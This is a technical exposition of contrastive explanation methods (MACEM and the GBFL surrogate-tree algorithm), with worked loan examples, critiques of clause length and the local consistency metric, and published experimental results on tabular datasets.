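MACEM starts from the input row. At each step, it moves the row in the direction that lowers the objective fastest, cancels any change too small to justify its penalty, and moves the row back into the permitted region if it has left. It returns the row with the smallest penalty among those it visited that have the required class.

Without access to the black box's internals, MACEM has to estimate the direction. It takes a small step of length $\mu$ in a random direction $u_j$, checks how much the objective $g$ changes, and averages over $m$ such trials:

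$$\widehat{\nabla}g(z)=\frac{F}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{g(z+\mu u_j)-g(z)}{\mu}\,u_j,$$

where $F$ is the number of features. (The formula in the MACEM paper divides by $\mu$ twice, apparently a misprint.) With the published settings of 50 directions and 100 steps, one search takes at least 5,000 queries. A PP and a PN for each of 1,000 applicants would take more than ten million.

Dhurandhar and colleagues bound the error of this estimate, but their bound assumes that the function changes smoothly, whereas the scores of a decision tree or a random forest change in jumps. If none of the 50 trial steps crosses a threshold, the scores stay the same and the estimate contains no information about which way the boundary lies.

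Categories have no natural order, so MACEM ranks them by how common they are. If a value occurs $n_v$ times and the most common one occurs $n_{\max}$ times, its position is

$$r_v=\frac{n_{\max}-n_v}{n_{\max}-1}.$$

Suppose that 11 loans are for cars, 6 for furniture and 1 for education. The categories' positions are then 0, 0.5 and 1. The search moves along this scale and rounds to the nearest real category before each query. Two categories with the same count get the same position, so the search can't distinguish between them, and a PN can never replace a category with a more common one. Dhurandhar and colleagues also describe an alternative that averages over randomly drawn categories. They consider it better founded, but it needs many more queries, and they did not use it in their experiments.

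### A rejected loan application

The MACEM paper illustrates the method with a loan application from German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 applicants with 20 features each. The black box, here a decision tree, rejected the application.

The PP search moved the features towards their base values for as long as the tree kept rejecting the applicant. The tree still rejected the applicant without the need for a co-applicant and with less credit card debt, so those two facts were not needed for the rejection. The PN search moved features away from their base values until the tree approved the applicant, which took a combination of more money in the checking account, a lower instalment rate and no dependants.

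Because the tree was small, the researchers could compare such explanations with an input's path through it. In one German Credit case, the first two tests on the path used the two most important PP features, and the last two used the first and third most important PN features. They saw a similar pattern for over 80% of inputs in German Credit and in a dataset on smells. PPs thus tended to involve the broad tests near the top of the tree, while PNs tended to involve the finer tests near the leaf.

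### Results on five datasets

Dhurandhar and colleagues tested MACEM on black-box decision trees with a maximum depth of five and random forests of 100 trees. They compared it with LIME, whose local linear models do not produce contrast points. To create substitutes for these points, the researchers took the features that LIME marked as helpful or harmful and set them to their base values.

Every PP and PN that MACEM returned had the required class. Between 33% and 96% of LIME's stand-ins for PPs had it, as did between 9% and 49% of its stand-ins for PNs. This comparison favours MACEM, which searches directly for points that meet this requirement. MACEM's 100% also covers only the points it returned, so it doesn't show how often MACEM found nothing.

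The researchers also tested whether MACEM had picked the right features. The best possible PP or PN is unknown, so they used as a reference a training row that met the conditions and lay close to the base values. The table shows, for the random forests, how much MACEM's most important features overlapped with those of the reference row.

| Dataset | Rows | Features | Overlap for PPs | Overlap for PNs |
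|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | 20 | 71% | 30% |
| HELOC (home-equity credit) | 10,459 | 24 | 90% | 55% |
| Sky Survey (astronomy) | 10,000 | 17 | 79% | 90% |
| Vertebral Column (health) | 310 | 6 | 94% | 100% |
| Olfaction (smells) | 476 | 4,869 | 82% | 75% |

MACEM beat LIME in 19 of the 20 comparisons of this kind, which covered PPs and PNs for both trees and forests. But if MACEM's point was closer to the base values than the training row was, that point became the reference, so the overlap was perfect by definition. Even so, the PN figures for the two credit datasets are low.

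A finance expert and a neuroscientist each judged 50 explanations without knowing which method had produced them. For the decision tree, the finance expert found 41 of MACEM's PPs and 39 of its PNs reasonable, compared with 34 and 15 for LIME. The neuroscientist's figures were similar. These results support the claim that MACEM's explanations make sense to specialists, but the evidence is weak because each field had only one judge.

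### When there is no pertinent negative

MACEM's search begins at the input, and for inputs far from the boundary most early steps leave the class unchanged. This leaves fewer candidates, and sometimes perhaps none. Dhurandhar and colleagues offer this as a reason why the PNs were less accurate than the PPs.

The base values can also rule out a PN altogether. Pedapati and colleagues restate the searches with a limit on how many features may differ, and they require each feature of a PN to stay on the same side of its base value as in the input. The lender in the earlier example approves anyone earning 60 thousand or more. More than half the applicants earn at least 63 thousand, so suppose the median is 65 thousand. The table compares the results with this median as the base value and with a base value of zero, ignoring the margin $\kappa$.

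| Base salary (thousands) | Applicant | PP | PN in MACEM | PN as restated for GBFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | Earns 50, rejected | Just under 60 | 80 | None |
| 65 | Earns 70, approved | 65 | Just under 60 | None |
| 0 | Earns 50, rejected | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 0 | Earns 70, approved | 60 | None | None |

With the default base value, the median, MACEM gives the rejected applicant a pertinent negative (PN) of 80 thousand, although a salary of 60 thousand would be enough for approval. The applicant's salary is 15 thousand below the median, and a PN may not be closer to the median than that. Under the stricter rule, the salary may only fall, so no PN exists. Under that same rule, the raise from 50,000 to 70,000 in the loan example from Pedapati and colleagues counts as a PN only if the base salary is 50,000 or less.

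PPs depend on the base values too. If the black box approves a row made up entirely of base values by a sufficient margin, that row is the best PP for every approved applicant and gives no information about where the boundary lies. Dhurandhar and colleagues noticed that many inputs in a class share a PP, and they saw this as making PPs more global.

### Many contrast points for one input

Even when a PN exists, it is rarely the only one. A rejected applicant might get the loan with a higher salary or with a smaller debt. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) counted the alternatives for XGBoost models on 21 datasets. For each input, they tried to list every change that flips the class while altering as few features as possible, treating values between the same two thresholds as one. They finished for 3,327 of 3,755 inputs. The median input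 had 19 such changes, and one had 17,697.

Counting features ignores the size of the changes, so a distance like MACEM's would break many of these ties. But which counterfactual is closest then depends on how the features are scaled. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a woman of 30 with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. Of five counterfactuals, the one with the fewest changes raises her income to €28,000 and changes her gender to male. The one at the shortest scaled distance raises her income to €26,000, makes her job permanent and adds a year to her age. A lender who wanted to hide that gender mattered could look at both results and then choose the scaled distance. MACEM's objectives, as written, add up changes in different features without scaling them, so its explanations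 depend on how the user has prepared the data.

Randomness in the search also affects explanations. Hinns and colleagues ran DiCE, a widely used generator, on Adult Income with 50 random seeds. The version they used swaps in feature values from other rows and stops at the first combination that flips the class. Changing the seed altered the average number of changed features more than retraining the random forest did. Switching to another of DiCE's search procedures altered it even more. MACEM also relies on random directions, so two runs on the same input can produce different explanations.

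Different generators can give very different explanations of the same decision. Ignatiev and colleagues ran three of them on all 3,755 inputs. For XGBoost, the median counterfactual changed 2 features with DiCE, 3 with Growing Spheres, which samples progressively further from the input, and 16 with Wachter and colleagues' method. For small neural networks, the medians were 2, 9 and 15. Some of the gap arises because Wachter and colleagues' method minimises the total size of the changes rather than their number. It also failed to return a valid counterfactual for 8% of inputs with XGBoost and 11% with the neural networks.

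Even closely related generators can change different features. *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) compared DiCE on flight data with a variant restricted to changes that people can perceive. On average, only 33% to 38% of the features changed by either method were changed by both. In *CEL*, Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) compared 14 methods on the same datasets and found that none was best overall. Some produced closer counterfactuals, some changed fewer features, and others stayed nearer to realistic data.

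A surrogate trained to agree with MACEM's points may therefore contradict a letter the lender generated with DiCE, even if both explanations are true of the black box. Applicants may also see more than one explanation. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that no procedure can produce a single counterfactual sufficient for contesting a decision, and recommends letting people query the model several times. The surrogate would then have to agree with contrast points applicants chose themselves.

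## Turning contrast points into boolean features: the 2020 algorithm

A contrast point is a row of values, but a decision tree needs tests that are true or false. GBFL turns the pertinent positive (PP) and pertinent negative (PN) of each training row into one such test, then grows a small tree from these tests alone.

Suppose a lender's black box rejects Ana, who owes 30 thousand and earns 50 thousand. Her PP is a debt of 20 thousand and a salary of 40 thousand, at which the black box would still reject her. Her PN has the same debt as she has now but a salary of 70 thousand, at which it would approve her. Her rejection is therefore associated with a debt of at least about 20 thousand and a salary below about 70 thousand. GBFL writes this as a clause, which is a set of conditions on feature ranges joined by "and". Although the clause comes from Ana's case, it is true or false for any applicant.

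Pedapati and colleagues build the surrogate in four steps:

1. For each feature, they choose a grid of permitted thresholds.
2. They use MACEM to find a PP and a PN for every training row.
3. They turn each row's PP and PN into one clause, with thresholds from the grid.
4. They make a table with a row for each training input and a column for each clause, enter 1 where the clause is true and 0 where it is false, and train a small transparent model on the table.

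The table leaves out the original features. A tree trained on it can use an applicant's salary only through the clauses that mention salary.

### Choosing the permitted thresholds

If every clause used the exact values of its PP and PN, almost every training row would produce a different clause. A grid reduces the number of distinct clauses because rows with similar contrast points get the same thresholds.

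To place the grid points, GBFL first estimates how the values of a feature are distributed. It puts a small bump at each of the $m$ training values $v_i$ and averages the bumps into a smooth curve, called a kernel density estimate:

$$\hat p(t)=\frac{1}{hm}\sum_{i=1}^{m}K\!\left(\frac{t-v_i}{h}\right),$$

where $K$ is the shape of the bump and $h$ its width. The area under the curve to the left of $t$, written $F(t)$, estimates the share of values below $t$. GBFL then solves

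$$F(g_k)=\frac{k}{N}\qquad\text{for } k=1,\dots,N-1,$$

and adds the lowest and highest values that the feature can take as $g_0$ and $g_N$. Each of the $N$ intervals between neighbouring grid points should therefore contain about the same number of rows, and the thresholds lie close together where the data are dense.

The listed settings are 30 grid points per feature for three of the six datasets in the experiments, 20 for one and 10 for two. An interval holds about 3.4% of the rows with 30 points and about 11% with 10.

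The clauses that Pedapati and colleagues print do not fit this description. On Magic, an astronomy dataset, every non-zero threshold for one angle is a multiple of 90/29. On WDBC, which has measurements of cell nuclei from breast tumours, the thresholds for one area measurement run from 185.2 to 4,254 in steps of 678.13 or multiples of it. The thresholds for Sky Survey are also evenly spaced, in nineteenths of a feature's highest value. Quantiles would follow this pattern only if the values themselves were spread evenly.

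The paper's wording may explain the mismatch. It describes the aim as "equally spaced intervals such that every interval has equal probability", but most features don't allow both equal spacing and equal probability. The printed clauses, at least, seem to come from an evenly spaced grid, which may put most rows of a skewed feature into one or two intervals. One of the paper's reviewers suggested testing a different grid, and clauses without any grid, to see how much this step affects the results.

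### From two contrast points to one clause

GBFL goes through the features one at a time. For a feature whose value in the input, $x$, lies above the base value $b$, it can add two pairs of bounds.

If the PP's value $p$ also lies above $b$, the feature has to stay at least that far from the base value. GBFL takes the grid point between $b$ and $p$ that is closest to $p$ as the lower bound. For the upper bound, it finds the first grid point above $x$ and moves $\Delta$ grid points further up.

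If the PN's value $n$ lies above $x$, the feature must stay below $n$, so GBFL sets the upper bound to the grid point between $x$ and $n$ that is closest to $n$. For the lower bound, it starts at the first grid point below $x$ and moves $\Delta$ grid points further down.

For a feature below its base value, all directions reverse. The skip parameter $\Delta$ is the same for all features. Pedapati and colleagues choose it by cross-validation (repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest), and the values they list are between 2 and 4. The bounds that depend on $\Delta$ keep the clause close to the input. Without them, Ana's clause would cover any debt above 20 thousand, although her two contrast points are evidence only about applicants fairly similar to her.

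With $\Delta=1$, Ana's clause works out as follows (in thousands):

| | Debt | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | 10 | 40 |
| PP | 20 | 40 |
| Input | 30 | 50 |
| PN | 30 | 70 |
| Grid | 0, 5, 10, 15, 18, 25, 35, 45 | 20, 30, 40, 48, 55, 65, 80 |
| Range from the PP | 18 to below 45 | none |
| Range from the PN | none | 40 to below 65 |

For debt, the grid point just below the PP's 20 is 18, and the first two above Ana's 30 are 35 and 45. For salary, the grid point just below the PN's 70 is 65, and the first two below Ana's 50 are 48 and 40. The PP leaves salary at its base value and the PN leaves debt unchanged, so no grid point lies in the required interval in either case. Pedapati and colleagues do not specify what happens then, and the example assumes that GBFL adds no condition.

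The clause, "debt from 18 to below 45 and salary from 40 to below 65", is true for Ana and her PP but false for her PN, whose salary is 70. A model that rejected everyone who satisfies the clause and approved everyone else would agree with the black box on all three rows.

This result depends on $\Delta$. With $\Delta=0$, the salary range would start at 48, and the clause would be false for Ana's PP, whose salary is 40. Larger values of $\Delta$ make it less likely that the clause excludes the PP, but don't rule it out. For example, the settings for a dataset of credit card customers use 30 grid points and $\Delta=3$. Suppose an applicant earns more than 90% of the others, her PP has the median salary, and her PN has a salary several grid points above hers. The range then starts three to four intervals below her salary, between the 76th and the 80th percentile, so the clause excludes the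 PP.

The grid can also fail to exclude a PN. If no grid point lies between the input's value and the PN's, no threshold can separate them. This is most likely for inputs near the decision boundary, because their PNs are close to them.

### Training a model on the table

Now add three more applicants, and suppose that the black box approves anyone whose salary is more than 2.2 times the debt. This rule fits everything said about Ana. With the same base values, grid and $\Delta$, the four applicants get these clauses:

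| Applicant | Debt, salary | Black box | PP | PN | Clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30, 50 | reject | 20, 40 | 30, 70 | Debt 18 to below 45 and salary 40 to below 65 |
| Ben | 34, 68 | reject | 20, 40 | 34, 77 | Debt 18 to below 45 |
| Cara | 12, 50 | approve | 10, 40 | 25, 50 | Debt 5 to below 18 |
| Dan | 20, 70 | approve | 10, 40 | 34, 70 | Debt 15 to below 25 |

Ana's and Cara's clauses are true for the input and the PP and false for the PN. Ben's clause is also true for his PN, because no grid point lies between 68 and 77. Dan's clause is false for his PP, because its debt of 10 is below the range.

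Evaluating every clause on every applicant gives the training table:

| | Ana's clause | Ben's clause | Cara's clause | Dan's clause | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | reject |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | reject |
| Cara | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | approve |
| Dan | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | approve |

Here the last column holds the black box's predictions, because a surrogate is meant to imitate the black box. The published pseudocode does not make clear whether the tree is trained on these predictions or on the true labels.

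Any method that accepts columns of zeros and ones can use such a table. In their main experiments, Pedapati and colleagues grow trees with CART, to a height of at most five tests. *Learning Global Transparent Models from Local Contrastive Explanations* (Pedapati, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, also reports fitting logistic regression to two datasets. Logistic regression gives each clause a weight, adds up the weights of the clauses that are true for an input, and converts the sum into a probability. A penalty on the size of the weights sets most of them to zero, which removes those clauses from the model.

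They did not fit rule lists, but a rule list could use the same columns. A learning algorithm would choose some clauses, put them in order and attach a class to each. For the four applicants, it could produce "if Dan's clause is true, approve; otherwise, if Cara's clause is true, approve; otherwise, reject". A tree that tests Dan's clause first and Cara's second makes the same decisions.

Joining all the clauses from rejected applicants with "or" would also produce a two-level boolean rule for rejection, without a learning algorithm. The earlier version of the paper mentions this possibility but warns that the rule would be far too long and might not work on new data.

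### Why correct clauses can produce a wrong tree

The tree just described classifies all four applicants correctly, so its fidelity on the training rows is 100%. But the black box rejects Ana's PP, and the tree approves it because a debt of 20 thousand makes Dan's clause true. The tree also rejects Ana's PN, which makes neither Dan's nor Cara's clause true, while the black box approves it. Ana's clause would have classified her and both her contrast points correctly, but the tree doesn't use it.

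In a real application, the tree also leaves out nearly all the clauses. A tree of height five has at most $1+2+4+8+16=31$ splits, and any one input passes through at most five of them. The credit card dataset has 30,000 rows, three quarters of which are used for training, so there can be up to 22,500 clauses to choose from. Some rows produce identical clauses, which reduces the number, but it is still far larger than 31.

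CART also chooses clauses by how well they separate the classes of the training rows, and the table has no rows for the PPs and PNs. The last step doesn't check the tree's predictions on these contrast points or penalise wrong ones.

Using a row's clause is not enough either. For example, this rule list starts with Ana's clause: "if Ana's clause is true, reject; otherwise, if Dan's clause is true, approve; otherwise, if Ben's clause is true, reject; otherwise, approve". It classifies the four applicants and Ana's PP correctly, but it wrongly rejects her PN. Ana's clause is correctly false for the PN, so the later rules decide. Dan's clause is also false and Ben's is true, so the list rejects the PN.

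No other model trained on this table could avoid the error without making a new one. Ana's PN, with a debt of 30 and a salary of 70, makes Ben's clause true and the other three false, as does Ben's own row. Any tree, rule list or logistic regression that uses only these columns must therefore give the two rows the same class, but the black box approves one and rejects the other.

The grid causes this problem even with an unlimited number of clauses. Two rows that lie in the same interval on every feature satisfy exactly the same clauses, so the surrogate gives them the same prediction. In the first section's loan example, 400 of the 1,000 applicants earn less than the required 60 thousand, and all of them are told that 60.5 thousand would be enough. If 11 grid points divide the data into equal shares, one point falls almost exactly at 60 thousand, and a surrogate can split there.

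With 10 grid points, the two nearest the boundary are at the salaries of roughly the 333rd and 444th lowest-paid applicants. The 67 rejected applicants between the 333rd and the boundary then each fall in the same interval as their own counterfactual. Whatever the surrogate predicts for that interval, it will be wrong about either the applicant or the counterfactual.

GBFL therefore doesn't guarantee agreement with the local explanations, although the transformed dataset is described as consistent with them "by design" in the abstract of the earlier version. The clauses give the tree learner candidate tests with bounds near the black box's decision boundary, which is plausibly why the trees agreed with the contrast points more often than most of the models they were compared with in the 2020 experiments.

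### How long a clause gets

Pedapati and colleagues argue that clauses stay short if the explanations are sparse. A PP is $k$-sparse if it differs from the base values in at most $k$ features, and a PN is $k$-sparse if it differs from the input in at most $k$. If the PP and PN each contribute a condition for every feature that differs, the clause involves at most $2k$ features. Ana's explanations have $k=1$, and her clause involves two features.

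Even when this argument works, it limits the number of features, not conditions. GBFL adds a second bound to each feature's range, so $2k$ features can mean $4k$ conditions. Ana's clause has four conditions. MACEM also cannot fix $k$ in advance because it only penalises changes, although Pedapati and colleagues report that $k$ is usually about the same for many training rows.

The published formula doesn't actually support the limit. Before rounding to the grid, the clause for an input with PP $p$ and PN $n$ is

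$$\prod_{j:\,p_j>b_j}\!\mathbf{1}[z_j>p_j]\prod_{j:\,p_j<b_j}\!\mathbf{1}[z_j<p_j]\prod_{j:\,n_j>b_j}\!\mathbf{1}[z_j<n_j]\prod_{j:\,n_j<b_j}\!\mathbf{1}[z_j>n_j],$$

where $z$ is the row to be tested and $b_j$ is the base value of feature $j$. The first two products cover the features in which the PP differs from the base values, so they have at most $k$ conditions. The last two cover the features in which the PN differs from the base values, including those it left exactly as they were in the input. If a row differs from the median in all 20 of its features, as rows of continuous measurements often do, these products contain 20 conditions even if the PN changed only one feature.

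The formula also makes clauses false for the inputs they come from. Ana's PN leaves her debt at 30. Because 30 is above the base value of 10, the formula requires a debt below 30, but Ana owes exactly 30. The earlier version of the paper avoided both faults by restricting the last two products to features that the PN had changed. The published formula omits this restriction, perhaps by accident. The algorithm with the grid handles unchanged features better, because no grid point can lie between two equal values. But if a program adds the bound that depends on $\Delta$ anyway, every feature gets a condition.

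The printed clauses show how long clauses became in practice. On Sky Survey, each of the four most important clauses in the tree has 18 conditions, an upper and a lower bound on each of the same nine features. On Magic, where MACEM found no PNs, the five most important clauses have six to nine conditions on five features. On WDBC, the third-ranked clause has 32 conditions and involves all 30 measurements of the cell nuclei. If the $2k$ limit held for that clause, at least one of the two explanations behind it must have involved 15 or more features.

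Some of these conditions exclude nothing, such as the two of seven in the top Magic clause that require a length and a width to be at least zero. All four Sky Survey clauses have the same ranges for redshift, date of observation and position north or south in the sky. Pedapati and colleagues take this repetition as a sign that these features and ranges are likely to matter most.

### The dispute over readability

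Two of the four NeurIPS reviewers of the paper by Pedapati and colleagues objected to these clauses. Reviewer 1 disputed the paper's description of the trees as "reasonably easy to parse" because their tests were so long and repetitive, and thought this could limit the method's use. Reviewer 2 asked whether GBFL's trees were much more complicated than the trees they were compared with. All the trees had a height of five or less. But each test in an ordinary tree involves one threshold, while Reviewer 2 described GBFL's tests as bounding every feature in the dataset from both sides.

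Pedapati and colleagues replied that the length of a clause depends on how sparse the PPs and PNs are, and that their own step adds no complexity. They pointed out that the Sky Survey clauses involve only 9 of the 17 features. They also cited Rudin for the view that people can find a short enough reason by inspection, even in rules several pages long.

Reviewer 1 accepted the point about sparsity but asked whether one could drop some conditions from each clause without losing much consistency or accuracy. Reviewer 2 said the reply had missed the question, which was whether the trees were significantly more complex than the alternatives, not whether they were too complex to read. The summary of the reviews called the ideas valuable and the evaluation convincing, but urged Pedapati and colleagues to state the method's scope more clearly, for example its long conjunctions and its restriction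 to tabular data.

One can estimate the answer to Reviewer 2's question from the printed clauses. *Interpretable DNFs* (Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel, 2025) defines a classifier as interpretable if each of its decisions has an explanation small enough for a person to understand easily. In an ordinary tree of height five, the path to any leaf is such an explanation, with at most five conditions. In a GBFL tree, one failed condition is enough to explain why a clause is false, but explaining why a clause is true requires all of its conditions.

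Suppose every clause in the Sky Survey tree bounds the same nine features, as the four printed ones do. The ranges from all the true clauses on a path then merge into one range per feature, which takes at most 18 conditions. A path with one true clause and four false ones can need 22 conditions, more than four times as many as a path in an ordinary tree, while a path with five false clauses needs only five. The whole tree can have up to 31 clauses with 18 conditions each, or 558 thresholds, compared with 31 in an ordinary tree.

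These figures support Reviewer 2's suspicion, but they do not show that the trees are useless. Pedapati and colleagues stress that people can trace and audit every decision, and this remains true at 22 conditions. An auditor checking one rejection can work through the conditions by hand, but a loan officer would find it much harder to learn from the tree how the lender's model treats applicants in general.

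### Experiments with human readers

Pedapati and colleagues did not test their trees on readers, but others have measured what makes rules slow or difficult to use. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports experiments in which participants used invented if-then rules to recommend meals or medicines to aliens, so that no one could rely on prior knowledge. The researchers recruited 900 people online and analysed the answers of the 367 who met their criteria, mainly by passing the practice questions.

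Each additional line in the rules added about one second to the time for a correct answer. Each additional concept (a combination of conditions that recurred in the rules) added about six seconds. Repeating the same condition in several lines had no statistically significant effect on response time. None of these changes significantly affected accuracy, perhaps because the instructions put accuracy before speed.

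This suggests that the repeated ranges in GBFL's clauses, which Reviewer 1 complained about, may burden readers less than the number of different clauses does. A clause is much like one of these concepts, since both are combinations of conditions that a reader has to work out before using them. Participants answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out each concept in place instead of using a name defined elsewhere, so giving each clause a short name and defining it in a separate list might slow readers down. But with 18 conditions per clause, spelling everything out would make the tree diagram very large, and Lage and colleagues tested nothing that long.

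The study also compared three kinds of question, in which participants predicted a recommendation, checked one, or decided whether changing one fact would alter the outcome. Questions about a change took about 9 to 21 seconds longer than predictions, and participants got more of them wrong. Checking a counterfactual letter against a surrogate requires answering this kind of question, so GBFL's long clauses cause the most trouble in the task it is meant to support.

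Removing conditions from an explanation can help its readers. In *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026) taught people to classify flowers, mushrooms and cacti from two explained examples of each. Every plant or mushroom had six attributes. One group saw full explanations. A second saw explanations without the conditions that made no difference to the classification of the cases in the study. A third saw explanations that merged conditions with the same effect, such as "lives in water" and "lives in mud", and a fourth saw explanations with both changes. Participants then classified six new cases in each domain without help.

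Removing irrelevant conditions made people significantly faster, and merging conditions made them significantly more accurate. This bears on Reviewer 1's suggestion to shorten the clauses. The requirement that a length be at least zero is irrelevant in this sense, and GBFL could drop it without changing any predictions. It is unclear whether GBFL could drop enough of the other conditions on WDBC, where a clause has 32 conditions.

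Readers' ratings are a less reliable guide than their times and errors. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) examined an effect in which people rated longer rules as more plausible, contrary to the usual assumption. Its second experiment tested whether the effect disappeared among participants who understood that "and" requires all the conditions to hold. A reader who sees an extra condition as an extra reason rather than a further restriction would naturally prefer a longer rule.

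Preferences also vary by profession. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) compared a formula that multiplies features with three simplified rules, as ways of writing models for loans and online fraud. With each form, participants correctly answered 92% to 100% of the questions about how a condition affected the prediction. They found all three simplified rules easier than the formula. But people in finance and risk chose a rule based on the direction of each feature's effect in 57% of their assessments, while AI researchers chose point-based rules in 72% of theirs.

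The type of model matters as well as the length of its rules. In the test of BETA, readers did better with unordered rules than with an ordered list, and according to *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021), an earlier experiment had the same result. Sabbatini's *A Parametric Model of Cognitive Complexity for Symbolic Knowledge-Based Decision Systems* offers the explanation that readers have to keep all the earlier rules in mind to understand one rule in an ordered list, though this is based on a formal model and not on tests with readers. In a rule list built from GBFL's table, the fifth rule would apply only to inputs that had failed four clauses of up to 18 or 32 conditions each.

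Sabbatini's model treats the number of rules and the number of conditions in each rule as separate sources of effort. GBFL's limit of five tests on a path controls only the number of rules. Limiting the number of conditions would require sparser contrast points or a further step that shortens the clauses, and either change could affect how well the tree agrees with the black box.

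## Measuring local consistency, and what the 2020 experiments found

Nothing in GBFL's algorithm forces the finished tree to agree with the black box's contrast points, so Pedapati and colleagues needed a way to measure whether it does. Their metric, local consistency, counts an input only if the surrogate passes three tests at once. Let $B$ be the black box, $T$ the surrogate, and $p(x)$ and $n(x)$ the pertinent positive (PP) and pertinent negative (PN) of an input $x$. The input counts if

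$$T(x)=B(x),\qquad T(p(x))=B(x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad T(n(x))\neq B(x).$$

Local consistency is the share of inputs that count as consistent. Pedapati and colleagues also report the share that pass the PP test and the share that pass the PN test separately.

A perfect copy of the black box scores 100%, but so can a surrogate that matches it only at the three points tested for each input and differs elsewhere.

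### Scoring four applicants by hand

The four applicants from the clause example show how the count works. In that example, the black box approves anyone whose salary is more than 2.2 times their debt. The small tree built from Dan's and Cara's clauses approves anyone with a debt of at least 5 thousand but less than 25 thousand and rejects everyone else.

| Applicant | Black box on the input | Tree on the input | Tree on the PP | Tree on the PN | Counts? |
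|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | reject | reject | approve | reject | no |
| Ben | reject | reject | approve | reject | no |
| Cara | approve | approve | approve | reject | yes |
| Dan | approve | approve | approve | reject | yes |

The tree's fidelity on these applicants is 100%, but its local consistency is 50%. Ana and Ben have the same PP (a debt of 20 and a salary of 40), so the tree loses half of its PP score on a single row. Many inputs can share a PP. If 600 of 1,000 applicants shared one, the surrogate's answer on that row would determine 60 percentage points of its PP score.

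The rule list from the same example, which tests Ana's clause first, classifies all four PPs correctly but still rejects Ana's and Ben's PNs. A third "model" that rejects everyone completes the comparison:

| Model | Fidelity | PP score | PN score | Local consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Rule list | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Always reject | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

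A constant classifier, which gives every input the same class, always has a local consistency of zero. If it agrees with the black box about an input, it gives the PN that same class and fails the PN test. This is useful because a constant classifier can have high fidelity on unbalanced data.

The PN score alone has no such protection, so a surrogate can raise it by disagreeing with the black box about the input itself. The constant classifier passes Cara's and Dan's PN tests because it is wrong about Cara and Dan. In general, a classifier that always outputs "reject" has a PN score equal to the share of inputs that the black box approves.

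### What the three tests miss

A counterfactual contains more information than the class of one point. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) notes that if a counterfactual is the nearest row with a different class, every closer row must have the input's class. If a rejected applicant earns 50 thousand and the nearest approved salary is 60 thousand, the black box rejects every salary in between. A surrogate that approved salaries from 54 to 57 thousand and from 60 thousand up, but rejected the rest, would pass the PN test and still contradict the explanation. The paper proposes treating the counterfactual as a rule about all the closer rows and checking a sample of them. One could test a surrogate on the same sample, provided the counterfactual is the nearest one. MACEM's PNs often aren't, because they can only move away from the base values.

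The score also depends on how far past the boundary the generator puts its points. In the loan example, the black box approves from 60 thousand and the surrogate from 63 thousand, so the surrogate fails the PN test for every rejected applicant if the PNs are at 60.5 thousand but passes for all of them if the PNs are at 64 thousand. In *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024), all but one of the generators compared often produced points well inside the favourable class rather than just past the boundary.

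Black and colleagues found that a counterfactual is more likely to remain valid on a similar model if the original model is confident around it and that model's scores change slowly there. A lender could raise the local consistency of every surrogate just by choosing such counterfactuals. It is therefore reasonable to compare the local consistency of two surrogates on the same counterfactuals, but not across datasets or counterfactual generators.

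*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of metrics for explanations, lists a different check on surrogates. It compares a surrogate's agreement with the black box before and after small changes to the inputs, and a smaller difference is better. In the loan example, agreement falls from 98% on the real applicants to 60% on their counterfactuals, a difference of 38 points. But a surrogate that agreed with the black box only half the time, both before and after the changes, would have a perfect difference of zero. Local consistency avoids this problem because the surrogate also has to agree with the black box on the original input.

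Another metric in the review, from Pornprasit and colleagues (2021), works in the opposite direction. It changes an input until a rule that covered it no longer applies, then checks whether the black box's prediction also changes. This would be a hard test for GBFL's longer clauses, because a clause with 18 conditions becomes false when any one of them fails, while the black box may react to only a few of them.

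*Beyond Prediction Similarity* proposes ShapGAP, which compares the two models' SHAP explanations. A SHAP explanation divides a prediction among the features that contributed to it. Like local consistency, ShapGAP is meant to detect surrogates that match only the black box's predictions. But it compares feature importance, so it would not directly show whether a contrastive explanation such as "earn 60.5 thousand and you are approved" holds for the surrogate.

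### The experiments

Pedapati and colleagues tested GBFL on six public tabular datasets. Sky Survey and Magic come from astronomy, Credit Card covers credit card customers, Diabetes and WDBC are medical, and Waveform contains signals of three types. For each dataset, they used a deep neural network as the black box and chose the architecture that gave the best results. The surrogates were CART trees with a height of at most five. They repeated the experiment on five random splits, with 75% of the rows for training and 25% for testing, and set the parameters by ten-fold cross-validation.

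The 2020 experiments compared GBFL with three other ways of training a tree. Standard training uses the original data and ignores the black box. Distillation uses the original features with the black box's predictions as labels. Augmentation adds the PPs and PNs to the original data as training rows.

| | WDBC | Sky Survey | Waveform | Credit Card | Diabetes | Magic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
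| **Local consistency (%)** | | | | | | |
| GBFL | 50.12 | 48.84 | 19.55 | 7.03 | 68.75 | 56.76 |
| Standard | 18.79 | 31.08 | 12.52 | 3.51 | 61.97 | 54.04 |
| Distillation | 22.47 | 33.59 | 5.48 | 4.52 | 64.58 | 56.04 |
| Augmentation | 5.92 | 3.86 | 7.03 | 2.01 | 58.85 | 57.24 |
| **Test accuracy (%)** | | | | | | |
| GBFL | 93 | 97.68 | 75.48 | 59.9 | 75 | 77.30 |
| Standard | 93 | 99.2 | 75.92 | 60.7 | 75.10 | 79.24 |
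| Distillation | 92.01 | 92.88 | 61.2 | 48.6 | 77.08 | 79.96 |
| Augmentation | 95.07 | 96.21 | 74.72 | 58.4 | 71.87 | 77.8 |
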